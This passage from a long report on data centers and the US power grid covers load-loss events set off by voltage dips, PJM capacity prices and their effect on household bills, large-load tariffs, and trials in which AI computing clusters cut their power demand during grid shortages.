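Plants that stay open are also breaking down more. *Deployable reserves shrinking as coal, gas forced outage rates rise* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that the energy plants couldn't produce because they were out of service rose in 2025 by 39.8 TWh for coal and 19.1 TWh for gas. The combined increase of about 59 TWh is not far below the 76 TWh a year by which US data center use grows in the Berkeley forecast. The comparison is rough because a breakdown in April matters much less than one during a heat wave.

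Data centers raise electricity demand, which makes it harder to keep the power on during a severe storm, but a storm can cause a shortage even without them. In February 2021, Winter Storm Uri froze power plants and gas equipment in Texas, and millions of people lost power.

NERC may also be too pessimistic about what companies will build. In *Review of NERC's 2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment*, Brooks, Goggin and Wilson (2026) recalculated the margins with fuller data on generation, imports and demand, and found less risk. They did the work for four environmental groups, which have reasons to resist the conclusion that the country needs to keep coal plants open. But their objection to NERC's demand projections is strong. NERC gets those projections from the regions, so data centers that utilities count twice can also be counted twice in its total.

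Most past warnings depended on the weather, so it is hard to say whether they came true. For the winter of 2025–26, NERC warned that several regions could struggle in extreme conditions. When Winter Storm Fern arrived in January, the system ran "very close to the edge", according to *Five Winters After Uri* (Patel, 2026). The following summer was expected to be easier, yet PJM declared five capacity alerts, the first on June 30, according to its July summary (PJM, 2026). These were at the lowest of three emergency levels, which doesn't involve cutting off customers.

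Recent seasons seem to have brought mostly close calls rather than blackouts from lack of supply. The warnings may still have been right, because grid operators prepare differently when they expect trouble. The long-term warning about PJM can't be tested until 2029.

Skinner noted that if supplies run short this winter, grid operators can, as a last resort, seek emergency authority from the Department of Energy to order large customers onto their backup generators. An orderly switch relieves the grid, but data centers create the second reliability problem when they all switch at once on their own.

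### How a voltage dip can remove a gigawatt of demand

At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a lightning arrester, which protects equipment from voltage surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt (kV) transmission line in Virginia and caused a short circuit. NERC's *Incident Review* describes how about 1,500 MW of data center demand then disappeared from the grid.

A short circuit draws a very large current, which pulls down the voltage nearby. In this case the voltage fell to between 25% and 40% of normal. Circuit breakers correctly disconnected the line within 42 milliseconds. Many faults on overhead lines are brief, such as when a branch touches a wire and falls away, so utilities usually set breakers to reconnect the line automatically in case the fault has cleared. This line's breakers tried three times at each end, but the arrester was still broken, so each attempt caused another short circuit. The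 area had six voltage dips in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds.

Even a dip that short can crash a computer. Data centers therefore have uninterruptible power supplies, which take over as soon as the voltage drops. Most use batteries and return the load to the grid moments after the voltage recovers. Another type uses a spinning flywheel to keep the power on while a diesel engine starts, and staff usually have to switch the building back to the grid by hand.

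Many of the data centers also had controls that counted the dips. Typically, after three dips in one minute, the building switched to backup power and stayed there until someone reconnected it. This makes sense for a single building because repeated dips suggest that the grid supply may be about to fail, and batteries can't carry the load for long.

The first three dips came within 16 seconds. At the third, about 1,260 MW dropped off the grid and did not return for hours. The utility's equipment had not disconnected any of it.

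The lost load came from many data centers rather than a single giant one. In his slides, *Data Center Event*, Bauer (2025) counted about 60 separate data center loads at 25 to 30 substations. Their losses ranged from 2 to 85 MW and averaged about 25 MW. The loads dropped together because they were subject to the same dips and had similar settings.

### Why losing demand is a problem

A sudden fall in demand can destabilize even a heavily loaded grid. Generators across eastern North America spin in sync to produce alternating current at 60 cycles per second, or 60 hertz (Hz). When a large load suddenly disconnects, turbines keep delivering the same power for a few seconds, and the surplus speeds up the generators, which raises the frequency. If it rises far enough, generators disconnect to prevent damage, which can leave the grid short of power.

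Voltage also rises when the load disappears. Heavily loaded lines lose voltage, so utilities install devices called capacitors to raise it. Without the load, the capacitors can push the voltage high enough to damage equipment or make more customers disconnect.

In July 2024, frequency reached 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to settle, while voltage peaked at 107% of normal. Operators switched off capacitors to lower the voltage. NERC judged that neither reading was dangerous. It was more concerned that utilities had always planned for the sudden loss of a big power plant but had no comparable plan for losing this much demand.

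### The bigger event of July 2026

A similar event followed in the same area on February 17, 2025. PJM puts that loss at about 1,500 MW, though DiGangi reported a NERC figure of 1,800 MW. According to the American Public Power Association, data centers cut their load by more than 1,000 MW twice in 2025, and by more than 100 MW many times.

At 7:56 a.m. on July 22, 2026, PJM had its largest loss of data center load yet. A wire pulled out of its metal sleeve on a 230 kV line, apparently because badly tightened bolts had made the sleeve overheat. About 3,800 MW of data center load moved to backup power, roughly 4% of the demand PJM was serving. These are preliminary findings by PJM and Dominion, the local utility, reported in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026).

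The load disconnected in two waves. The first 2,970 MW disconnected seconds after the line failed to reconnect for the third time, a pattern similar to the one in 2024. The drop in demand raised the voltage, and PJM says the high voltage caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. Dominion's timeline also shows a failed reconnection ten seconds before the second wave, so further voltage dips may have contributed. The two waves total 4,069 MW, which is more than the 3,800 MW figure, perhaps because some load had already come back.

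Grid frequency rose to 60.092 Hz. The loss of load was about two and a half times as large as in 2024, and the rise in frequency about twice as large. PJM reduced generation and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, while NERC allows 30. Customers returned to the grid within half an hour.

PJM says the event had no significant effect on reliability, but data center growth is more worrying. Northern Virginia's two main data center clusters have individual maximum loads of about 4,250 and 2,190 MW, so the loss equaled nearly 60% of the sum of the two. If the clusters doubled in size and the same share disconnected, the loss would exceed 7 GW.

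Texas has had more events, but smaller ones. ESIG's *Engaging with Large Loads* lists 24 events since November 2023 in which large electronic loads cut their use by 102 to 432 MW during a fault. All of these loads were cryptocurrency miners, according to ERCOT (2025), and in some cases the fault disconnected the line that supplied them. The Texas events are therefore weaker evidence about AI data centers than the Virginia ones. The Texas grid is much smaller than the eastern one, so losing the same amount of load would change its frequency more.

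### Are data centers too sensitive?

Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's Operating Committee, says data centers are "too sensitive" to voltage and disconnect too early. He wants them to get better at staying connected during brief disturbances, which is known as ride-through. Shalin Savalia, who designs data center power systems at Amazon Web Services, disagrees about the cause. In *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, a POWER Magazine commentary giving his own views, he argues that each setting made sense for its own building, but that nobody had coordinated the counting controls with the utility's reconnection attempts.

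For 2024, NERC's evidence supports Savalia's explanation, since most of the lasting loss came at the third dip. It also suggests cheaper remedies. Data centers could stop using controls that keep a whole campus off the grid for hours, and utilities could tell customers how their lines reconnect. NERC's review also advised utilities to consider data centers when setting up automatic reconnection.

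Changing the counters would not solve the whole problem. Some flywheel systems disconnect from the grid at the first dip, and someone has to reconnect them. The second wave in 2026 also seems to have been at least partly a response to high voltage. Savalia concedes that some existing data centers lack equipment that can ride through a disturbance, and that some design changes would take years.

### Power swings from AI training

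AI training can disturb the grid even when a data center stays connected. Thousands of chips calculate together at close to full power, then pause together to exchange results, and their power use drops until the next round begins. Each round may take a few seconds or less. If the chips in one building draw 80 MW while calculating and 50 MW while exchanging results, the effect is like a 30 MW load switching on and off every few seconds. At a site ten times as large, the swing would be 300 MW. If a training run crashes, power use drops even further.

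Data centers' power demand can change too fast for power plants to follow. Repeated fluctuations can make nearby lights flicker and add wear to generators. They are most dangerous when they match one of the grid's natural frequencies. Distant groups of generators naturally speed up and slow down slightly against each other, and a load that pulses at the same rate can amplify this motion, as well-timed pushes do for a child on a swing. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026) mentions oscillations that occur within seconds.

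Data center owners can install batteries or capacitors that charge during the pauses and discharge when the chips start up again. They can also have the chips do useless calculations during the pauses, which keeps demand steady but wastes electricity. Or they can limit how quickly the chips change their power use, which may slow training. Batteries look like the best choice for large sites because they smooth the load without interfering with the work, although they add to the cost of the building.

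Utilities can require a smoother load as a condition of service and let the developer choose how to provide it. But the concern about swings in power demand from AI training is based more on engineering analysis than on a record of serious incidents, since the gigawatt-scale events in Virginia came from data centers disconnecting.

### New standards, with ride-through still to come

NERC's reliability standards apply to companies that it registers, such as utilities and power plant owners. They don't yet apply to data centers, so NERC began by telling utilities and planners how to handle data centers. It issued a Level 2 alert on large loads in 2025, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads* (2026). NERC's *Level 3 Alert* (2026), its most serious type, followed on May 4, 2026. It set out essential actions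 on how companies model, study, monitor and control these loads, and recipients had to respond by August 3.

On July 16, six days before the big Virginia event, FERC decided that NERC's voluntary timetable was not enough. It ordered NERC to file, by December 31, standards for computational loads and rules for registering their owners or operators (National Law Review). NERC's draft standards passed their final industry ballot in October (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). In November, NERC and PJM sent FERC separate proposals (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

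Under NERC's drafts, as Wharton described them in August, utilities would have to set connection requirements for data centers, and planners would have to collect the data they need to simulate how data centers respond to a fault. This would help, because planners can't prepare for a loss of demand they don't know about. But the first standards set no minimum for ride-through, so a data center could meet them and still disconnect from the grid after three voltage dips. NERC expects to add a minimum in 2027.

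NERC (2026) would register only sites of at least 50 MW that connect at 100 kV or more. The loads that dropped off the grid in July 2024 averaged about half that size. Some of them probably belonged to larger sites, and NERC counts all of a site's connections together, but a cluster of smaller buildings below the threshold could still disrupt the grid.

Texas has moved faster, with an ERCOT rule that took effect on August 1, 2026. The rule specifies which voltage and frequency disturbances large computational loads must ride through and limits how abruptly they can return. *Large Load Risk* (Henry, 2026) reports that a NERC working group has proposed the rule as the starting point for a North American standard. *Large loads face reliability requirements under MISO proposal* (Howland, 2026) reports that MISO has proposed its own requirements for loads above 50 MW, with a separate category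 for those that include at least 25 MW of computing equipment.

Data center owners already have a reason to test their equipment and share the results. Savalia writes that when a facility's settings are in doubt, ERCOT tells planners to assume that it will disconnect if voltage falls below 75% of normal for 20 milliseconds and will not reconnect during the simulation. All six voltage dips in July 2024 were deeper and longer than that, so planners would assume that every such facility disconnected. An owner who can show that its equipment performs better gets a more favorable assumption in the study.

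## Do data centers raise other customers' bills?

Data centers do raise other customers' bills in PJM's region, where forecasts of their demand have added billions of dollars to what electricity customers pay. Nationally, however, prices rose more slowly between 2019 and 2024 in the states where demand grew faster. Both can be true because a new data center's effect on other customers' bills depends on what it costs to serve and how much of that cost its owner pays.

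### When more demand lowers the average price

EPRI's *Win-Win Watts* (2026), a paper in APEX's library, starts from the rule that new demand lowers the average price of electricity if each added unit costs less to serve than the current average. If each added unit costs more, the average price rises.

Suppose a utility has costs of $1,000 million a year and sells 10 TWh. To cover them, it must charge an average of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh), the unit on household bills. Data centers then buy another 2 TWh.

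| Added cost | Added cost per new kWh | Total cost | Total sales | New average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $160 million | 8 cents | $1,160 million | 12 TWh | 9.67 cents |
| $280 million | 14 cents | $1,280 million | 12 TWh | 10.67 cents |

Data centers could plausibly lower other customers' bills if the utility has spare capacity. The utility must pay for its existing plants, wires and offices whether it sells 10 TWh or 12, so the new customers take on part of those costs. Prices can also fall if new power plants produce electricity more cheaply than the old ones. Bills can rise if the utility has to build costly plants or long lines, or builds them for a data center that never uses as much power as planned.

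But a household's rate differs from the average price. Suppose the data centers add $160 million in costs and the utility attracted them with a rate of 7 cents. They pay $140 million, leaving $1,020 million for the original customers, whose price rises to 10.2 cents even though the average has fallen. If the data centers instead add $280 million in costs and pay all of it, everyone else still pays 10 cents, although the average has risen. The terms on which a data center buys its power therefore matter more to other customers than the average price does.

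EPRI adds that the right comparison is with future average costs. Many utilities are replacing old coal and gas plants anyway, and a large new customer can share the expense. This comparison is reasonable, but it makes the claim harder to test, because nobody can observe what the average would have been without the data center.

### EPRI's case for cheaper power

EPRI's paper concludes that new demand "sometimes" lowers prices. It bases this on the average-price rule, published price studies, earlier modeling and examples of contracts between utilities and large customers, and contains no new experiment or survey.

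Data centers look like good customers because they use power steadily. The average load on the US power system is about 55% of its peak, while planners often assume 70% to 90% for data centers. At 80%, a data center buys 45% more electricity per megawatt of peak demand than the system average, which spreads the cost of plants and lines over more kWh.

That advantage shrinks if a utility builds for a bigger load than it gets. Data centers use only about half of the grid connection they reserve, according to the Berkeley estimate, so their demand is no steadier than the whole system's when measured against the reservation.

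*How Power System Trends Impact Affordability* (Blanford, 2026), presented at a seminar in Washington in May, describes EPRI's modeling of a 23 GW system based on the southern part of PJM. When EPRI added 1 GW and then 5 GW of new load, the average cost of the extra generation was lower than the existing system's average, because the new load made fuller use of existing plants and of efficient new gas plants. This held even when EPRI raised the cost of new gas turbines by $500 per kilowatt, and costs fell further if data centers cut their use at the peak.

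These results cover generation only. For transmission, Blanford estimated that 1 GW of data center load would contribute about $136 million a year, enough to support 200 to 400 miles of lines, based on the average of 1.7 cents per kWh that customers pay. The $136 million estimate assumes the load averages about 91% of 1 GW. At 70%, it would be about $104 million.

Blanford listed several things that could cancel the savings. Connecting a data center to the grid may be expensive, and prices for power equipment have risen two to five times as fast as consumer prices since 2019. A data center may also fill slowly or close early, leaving other customers to pay for equipment it does not need. In regions with a capacity market, new demand can raise what customers pay existing power plants.

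EPRI considers savings for other customers more likely where electricity is already expensive, since new plants there may cost no more than the current average. Where power is cheap, a large new load may require investments that cost well above the average. Spare capacity has also become scarce in several regions. Prices are therefore least likely to fall in some of the places where cheap power has attracted developers.

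### Why a little extra demand costs so much in PJM

PJM holds an auction to pay power suppliers to be available in a future year. It forecasts peak demand, adds a reserve margin and buys capacity to cover the total. All suppliers in an area receive the same price, even if they would have accepted less. A forecast of more data centers can therefore raise the price of capacity that households were already using.

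Cheap new generation isn't enough to protect customers when their power is bought at market prices. In the invented example, suppose serving the data centers adds $160 million in costs, but their demand also raises the market price of the original 10 TWh. The average stays below 10 cents only if that increase adds less than $40 million, or 0.4 cents per kWh. If the market price rises by a full cent, the total cost is $1,260 million and the average is 10.5 cents.

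The prices below, in dollars per megawatt of capacity per day, come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). The last column shows the price PJM simulated for most of the region without a cap.

| Year of delivery, June to May | Price | Price × capacity bought | Simulated price without cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | No cap applied |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | No cap applied |
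| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $388.57 |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $529.80 |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $554.72 |

The 2024/25 price was unusually low, which makes the increase look larger. For 2018/19, the price was $164.77 and the total cost was $10.9 billion, but each of the last four auctions cost far more.

Joseph Bowring, head of PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, attributed 38% of the charges in the July 2026 capacity auction to data centers, according to Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026). Over the last four auctions, he attributed $29.4 billion to them, or 46% of the $63.6 billion total.

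Most of that money is for data centers that did not exist when PJM held the auctions. Utility Dive reported that the monitor attributed $23.1 billion from the first three of the four auctions to existing and forecast data centers. Energy Central's *Data centers were 40% of PJM capacity costs in last auction* attributes $21.3 billion of that, more than 90%, to forecasts above existing load. According to PJM (2025), data centers accounted for nearly all the demand growth it forecast for its December 2025 auction.

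If developers cancel some of these projects, customers will have paid more without getting much in return. In July 2026, PJM bought 99% of the capacity that suppliers offered. A lower forecast would have reduced the price, but it could hardly have changed how much PJM bought, since there was little left to buy.

The cost to households is noticeable but modest. Blanford estimated that PJM's capacity price comes to about 2 cents per kWh of retail sales. If data centers account for 38% of that, they add roughly 0.8 cents per kWh, or about $80 a year for an average American home. The figure is rough because data centers themselves pay some of the higher charges, and utilities with their own plants or long-term contracts don't pay the auction price on all their capacity (PJM 2026). When the July 2025 auction raised the price by 22%, PJM expected some customers' bills to rise by 1.5% to 5%, according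 to Energy Central's *PJM's Latest Capacity Auction*.

### Is PJM's own method to blame?

*Full of Cold Air* (Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, blames PJM more than data centers. The firm rebuilt the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity it needs, and estimates that errors in PJM's version will have cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. The article also criticizes the auction as badly designed. SemiAnalysis sells access to its own version of the model, so it has a commercial interest in the dispute.

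PJM's assumptions matter a great deal. The capacity it bought rose by 3,733 MW in the latest auction, but new plants and upgrades supplied only 525 MW. PJM attributes the increase mainly to a change in how much credit existing plants receive for their expected reliability, and to owners offering more of the capacity they already had. Revising these credits by a few percentage points can change the capacity total by as much as the output of several large power plants.

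The two explanations overlap. New demand is expensive because supply is tight, and PJM's model determines how tight supply appears to be. Adding the $12 billion to the monitor's estimate would therefore be wrong. Even with a better model, serving several gigawatts of new data centers would still cost money.

High prices should eventually attract new power plants. New Jersey regulators' *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) gives two reasons why investors have held back: they don't know how many data centers will be built, and PJM is considering major changes to the market. Customers are therefore paying prices that signal a shortage while getting very little new supply.

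### A cap on the price, and a shortage

The price cap began with a complaint by Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro. In April 2025, FERC approved his agreement with PJM to limit the price to about $325 and set a minimum of $175 for two auctions, S&P Global (2025) reported. The White House and the governors of all 13 PJM states later supported an extension, according to PJM's *Board Decision on Price Collar for 2028/2029 and 2029/2030 Capacity Auctions* (2026), and the limits now cover four auctions.

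The cap saved customers $13.1 billion in the first two auctions, according to a market monitor estimate reported by Utility Dive, and PJM's simulation implies another $13.3 billion in the third. PJM cautions that suppliers might have made different offers without the cap. The cap also lowers the monitor's estimate of what data centers cost customers, because additional demand can't push the price above the cap.

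But a cap can discourage investment, as PJM acknowledges, and PJM is already short of capacity. The July auction left it 6,831 MW below its reliability requirement, and the previous auction left it 6,516 MW below. The region as a whole had never fallen short before these two auctions. PJM's reserve margin for 2028/29 is 14.7%, compared with a target of 20%.

PJM planned a special "backstop" auction to buy the missing capacity, which raised the question of who should pay. Maryland's consumer advocate warned that the auction could expose customers to as much as $562 million in long-term costs (Azhar, 2026, *Maryland Consumer Advocate Challenges PJM Plan to Buy Power*). FERC approved only part of the plan because of concerns about how PJM would divide the costs, and PJM postponed the auction (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*).

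The next regular auction is due on December 9. The market monitor and state consumer advocates want PJM to delay it until data centers are removed from the forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut*). Advocates from Maryland and four other states have taken the request to FERC. PJM wants to go ahead, arguing that the price cap already protects customers and that a delay would be disruptive (Focal News, 2026, *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction*).

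Bowring would prefer to take data centers out of the regular auction permanently. Their owners would contract for their own power plants, and PJM would hold separate auctions, with 15-year contracts, for those that couldn't. Other customers would no longer pay for mistakes in forecasting data center growth. The data centers would probably pay more, but Bowring argues that they would get a more reliable supply.

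### What studies of retail prices have found

The best-known evidence that growth in electricity demand can help customers comes from a 2025 study by Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. They compared changes in each state's electricity sales and average retail prices between 2019 and 2024. According to EPRI's summary, a 10% increase in load was associated with an inflation-adjusted price reduction of 0.6 ± 0.1 cents per kWh. The relationship was weaker for residential prices.

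The study measured demand of all kinds, and it can't show that growth caused the lower prices. Companies prefer to build where they expect power to stay cheap, so cheap power may have attracted the growth. To address this problem, Watten and colleagues used miles of interstate highway, on the assumption that highways affect where data centers go but have no other connection with electricity prices. They found that new data centers lowered residential prices between 2019 and 2024, even after accounting for the choice of location. Blanford presented this result before it was published.

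This is better evidence of cause and effect if highways have no other connection with prices. That is debatable, because states with many miles of highway also tend to be large and have a lot of industry, and both can affect the cost of running a grid.

Dong and colleagues (2025) studied households instead. Using data from individual utilities between 1990 and 2022, they estimated that a 10% rise in residential sales lowers residential prices by 4%. But EPRI notes that the result mostly reflects short-term changes in demand caused by the weather. In a hot summer, a utility sells more power through the same wires, so the result is weak evidence of what happens when it has to build new ones for a gigawatt data center.

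None of these studies extends to June 2025, when PJM's customers began to pay the higher capacity prices. National demand had grown slowly until then, so many utilities still had spare capacity to serve new customers. The estimated benefit of 10% load growth, 0.6 cents per kWh, is slightly smaller than the 0.8 cents that data centers now seem to add through PJM's capacity market. Load growth probably did hold prices down in many states before 2025, but that is much weaker evidence of what it will do in regions that have run out of spare capacity.

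### Fuel, storms and old wires

Bills would have risen even without data centers. EPRI found that retail prices in most states roughly kept pace with inflation through 2024. In many parts of the country, the main cause of higher costs was spending on transmission and local distribution lines, much of it to replace old equipment. Blanford also cites the cost of modernizing the grid and making it more resilient, including against storms.

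PJM's wholesale costs roughly indicate the relative importance of fuel and capacity. Utility Dive reported that they rose from $43.5 billion in 2024 to $67 billion in 2025. Energy, the electricity itself, made up 60% of the 2025 total and cost 51% more than in 2024. Capacity costs rose by 262% but made up about 16% of the total, while transmission costs rose by 4.5%. From these figures, energy accounts for a little under 60% of the increase and capacity for about a third.

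Natural gas was much more expensive in 2025 than in 2024, and gas plants often set the price of power in PJM, so energy costs would have risen even without new data centers. But Bowring says data centers have also increased energy and transmission costs. More demand forces PJM to run more expensive plants, so it is hard to say how much of the increase in energy costs is due to fuel alone.

Over the longer term, policy may affect electricity prices more than the number of data centers does. EPRI's *Regional Load Growth and Power Sector Decarbonization*, a modeling study of the national power system, found that prices changed more with assumptions about policy than with demand growth. Even if that is right on average, a particular utility can still charge its customers for the costs left by a data center that closes early.

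### How large-load tariffs protect other customers

A large-load tariff is a set of special rates and contract terms for very large customers. Its main purpose is to make a data center pay for what the utility builds to serve it, even if the data center uses less power than planned.

Suppose a utility builds lines and a substation for a 200 MW data center and has to recover $20 million a year. If the data center uses only half the power and pays according to use, it covers $10 million, and other customers pay the rest. With a minimum payment equal to 80% of the contracted amount, it pays $16 million, leaving $4 million for other customers. A longer contract extends these payments. An exit fee covers some of the remaining cost if the data center leaves early, and the utility can claim collateral if the owner goes bankrupt.

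Georgia's utility commission approved rules of this kind in January 2025. They apply to new customers above 100 MW and provide for minimum bills and contracts of up to 15 years, compared with the usual five. Customers pay for transmission and distribution work as construction proceeds, and they bear the full cost of the power plants and lines needed to serve them. The utility must submit each contract to the commission within 30 days. EPRI describes the special terms as mandatory, but the title of the commission's announcement refers to a rule "to allow" them. If the terms are optional, a utility that wants to attract a data center might not use every protection.

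Louisiana's commission voted four to one to approve a contract for a single customer, Meta. The utility Entergy is building three gas plants with a total capacity of 2.26 GW for a Meta data center. Meta guarantees the plants' full annual revenue for 15 years and pays for a new substation. Environmental groups objected that Entergy had avoided the proper procedure for proposing gas plants and that other customers could end up paying for the plants.

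Their concern about cost is well founded, because power plants and transmission lines can last 30 to 50 years. If a utility spreads the cost of a plant evenly over 40 years, more than 60% remains unpaid after 15 years. Meta may well renew its contract, or other customers may need the power by then. If neither happens, Entergy's other customers could have to pay the remaining cost of plants built mainly for Meta. A utility can avoid this by recovering the whole cost during the contract. We Energies in Wisconsin proposed instead that a departing customer pay any unrecovered cost of plants built to serve that customer.

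In Pennsylvania, the utility PPL reached a settlement on a tariff for customers of at least 50 MW at one site, or 75 MW across several. They would sign up for at least ten years, with up to five years to reach full load. They would also face minimum payments and exit fees. EPRI reported in April that customers who agreed to reduce their use when asked could get a lower minimum payment. The state commission was still reviewing its policy on such tariffs, so the terms could change.

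A good contract can also lower other customers' bills. Amazon plans data centers in northern Indiana that will use 2.4 GW by 2032, about as much as all the other customers of the local utility, NIPSCO. An affiliate of NIPSCO is investing $7 billion in power plants and storage for the data centers, which keeps the main costs separate from other customers' rates. NIPSCO expects to return about $1 billion to those customers over 15 years, an average of $67 million a year. This is the utility's own forecast, however, and most of the data centers have not opened yet.

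### Costs that the tariffs miss

A tariff can fairly easily assign the cost of a substation built for one data center. Assigning the cost of an upgrade deep in the transmission network that many customers use is much harder. Howland (2026) reported in *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* that consumer advocates from five states complained in July that FERC's order on how PJM connects large loads did not deal with the cost of these network upgrades.

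State tariffs also can't undo the effect of data centers on PJM's capacity price. Even if a data center in Virginia paid for every wire and transformer that serves it, its demand could still raise the price of capacity for a household in New Jersey. Exit fees and minimum payments don't address this, but Bowring's separate auction would, and so would requiring each data center to bring its own new power plants.

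Technology companies have promised to cover these costs. In January 2026, Microsoft committed to paying rates high enough to cover the grid investments its data centers require. On March 4, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others signed a pledge at the White House to "build, bring, or buy" all the energy they need, and to pay for new infrastructure even if they don't use it. According to Utility Dive, Bowring thinks companies can't keep this pledge under PJM's current rules, because the regular auction spreads the effect of their demand across all customers.

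### Electricity bills in the 2026 elections

State politicians had taken up the issue well before the November elections. By April, lawmakers in at least six states had introduced or passed cuts to tax breaks for data centers, according to EPRI. Oklahoma's House passed a bill to make large customers pay for the infrastructure that serves them. Maine's legislature went furthest, sending the governor a bill to ban new data centers above 20 MW for 18 months.

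WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, published in November, reported that candidates of both parties had campaigned on utility bills and blamed data centers for them. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, but *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, from the AI policy publication Transformer, concluded that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Congress has limited control over household bills because the states regulate retail rates.

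## Can data centers use less power when the grid is short?

Data centers can cut their use of grid power for a few hours at a time. In trials since 2025, small clusters of AI chips have reduced their power by 10% to 40% with little effect on the most urgent jobs. Google has contracts with five US utilities that include 1 GW of such cuts. It is much less certain that a gigawatt campus can do the same, or that its owner would agree to do it often.

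### Slowing, pausing and moving the work

The quickest savings come from software. An operator can cap the power each chip draws, which slows the chip. Chips need a higher voltage to run faster, so the last bit of speed takes a disproportionate amount of power, and a mild cap cuts power by a larger percentage than it cuts speed. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) found that mild caps slowed AI jobs only modestly. Tighter caps slowed them more, especially jobs that trained a model from scratch.

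The operator can also pause jobs or give them fewer chips. Before pausing a training job, the operator saves its state, which takes little time compared with a run that lasts days or weeks. The paused work still has to run later, so pausing mostly moves electricity use to a time when the grid is less strained.

These methods suit training, fine-tuning (extra training that adapts a finished model to a task) and batches of requests that nobody is waiting for. A company can't delay live requests, but it can send them to another site that has a copy of the model, unused chips and a grid with spare power.

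### Cooling, batteries and generators

Cooling makes up 30% to 40% of a data center's load, according to EPRI's *Inside Flex MOSAIC™*. Operators can cool the building or a tank of water in advance, then turn the cooling down for tens of minutes when the grid is short.

Reducing cooling can probably cover a short gap in power supply, but not a shortage that lasts all afternoon. Rahkonen (2026), in *Grid flexibility classification gives structure to demand response*, an analysis for the data center advisory firm Uptime Institute, points out that grids usually run short in very hot or very cold weather. On a hot day, the cooling system is already close to its limit, and turning it down can make computers slow down or shut off within minutes. On a cold day, outside air does most of the cooling, so there is little to turn off.

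A data center with batteries can draw less from the grid while its computers run at full speed. Replacing 25 MW for five hours takes 125 MWh of storage, which the site must recharge before the next shortage. Rahkonen thinks batteries can last that long, especially at smaller sites or for partial cuts, but they take up space and are expensive for something an operator may use only a few dozen hours a year.

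Most large data centers already own backup generators. The main obstacle to using them when the grid is short is usually the environmental permit, which limits how many hours a year they can run. Diesel generators with the pollution controls needed for longer running cost 25% to 50% more to buy and operate than standard ones. A new site can also build its own gas engines or turbines and run them for days, but the owner then has to pay for a power plant.

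### DCFlex and its test sites

EPRI started DCFlex in 2024 as a three-year program. It now has more than 65 members, according to EPRI's *Data Center Flexible Load Initiative (DCFlex)*, and they advise on data center design, utility programs, grid planning, energy supply, and data centers connected to local distribution networks.

In May 2026, EPRI listed nine field demonstrations, some complete and others in progress. Most test flexible computing, at AI clusters in Phoenix, Chicago and London, at a cloud data center in North Carolina, and between Virginia and Illinois. A demonstration in Paris tests how equipment handles disturbances in the power supply. One in Dallas runs backup generators on fuel made from vegetable oil, and another in Texas uses AI to control computing jobs, batteries and cooling together. The ninth, in Manassas, Virginia, was still under construction.

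The trials below all involved Emerald AI, a company that sells software for adjusting AI work to the needs of the grid.

| Trial | Chips | Size | Work | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 256 NVIDIA A100 | About 100 kW, chips only | Training, fine-tuning and inference | 25% for 3 hours |
| London | 96 NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra | 130 kW | Mainly fine-tuning | 30% in under 40 seconds; 40% in about a minute; 10% for 10 hours |
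| Virginia to Illinois | 80 NVIDIA H100 at each site | 60 kW at each site | Simulated live requests | Power cap in Virginia for 3 hours |

Emerald AI has a commercial interest in good results, and its employees wrote most of the published accounts. National Grid's *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology* discloses that National Grid and NVIDIA, both partners in the London trial, own stakes in Emerald AI through their investment arms.

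### Phoenix: a quarter less power for three hours

The Phoenix trial took place in an Oracle data center in May 2025. Two local utilities required the cluster to cut its power use to 25% below its average during the afternoon or evening peak and hold it there for three hours, taking 15 minutes to ramp down and 15 to ramp back up. The cluster also had to avoid a surge when the delayed work resumed.

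Colangelo and colleagues sorted the jobs into four tiers. The strictest tier allowed no slowdown, and the other three allowed jobs to lose up to 10%, 25% or 50% of their average speed over three to six hours. The software chose which jobs to slow or pause based on the researchers' measurements of how each job responded.

The cluster met the utilities' terms on both May 1 and May 3. The researchers also re-enacted a California emergency from August 2020, with a 15% cut followed by another 10%. In all, they ran 33 experiments with 212 jobs, and every job stayed within its limit.

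Those limits were generous, however. All the jobs that trained models from scratch were in the most flexible tier, which allowed them to run at half speed. The result shows that the software can keep slowdowns within agreed limits, but not whether customers would agree to limits like these.

How much power a data center can cut also depends on the work it is running. In one experiment, 14 of the 32 machines handled inference that the software could not slow. If all the machines drew similar power, the other 18 had to cut theirs by about 44% to reduce the total by 25%. A data center that mostly answers live requests would be able to cut much less.

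### London: cuts without warning

The London trial in December 2025 was a harder test. Over five days, EPRI and National Grid sent 22 requests to a cluster run by the cloud company Nebius, some with no notice. Emerald AI's software had no advance information about when jobs would start or finish. *Power-Flexible AI Factories* (Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius, 2026) reports that the cluster met all of the more than 200 power targets in those requests.

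One test recreated a surge of nearly 1 GW in British demand after a football match in 2021, when millions of people turned on kettles and other appliances. The cluster cut its power use as the simulated demand rose. Another test recreated an emergency in August 2019, when two power plants stopped supplying 1.38 GW within seconds and about 1.1 million customers lost power. In that test, the cluster cut its power use by 30% in under 40 seconds.

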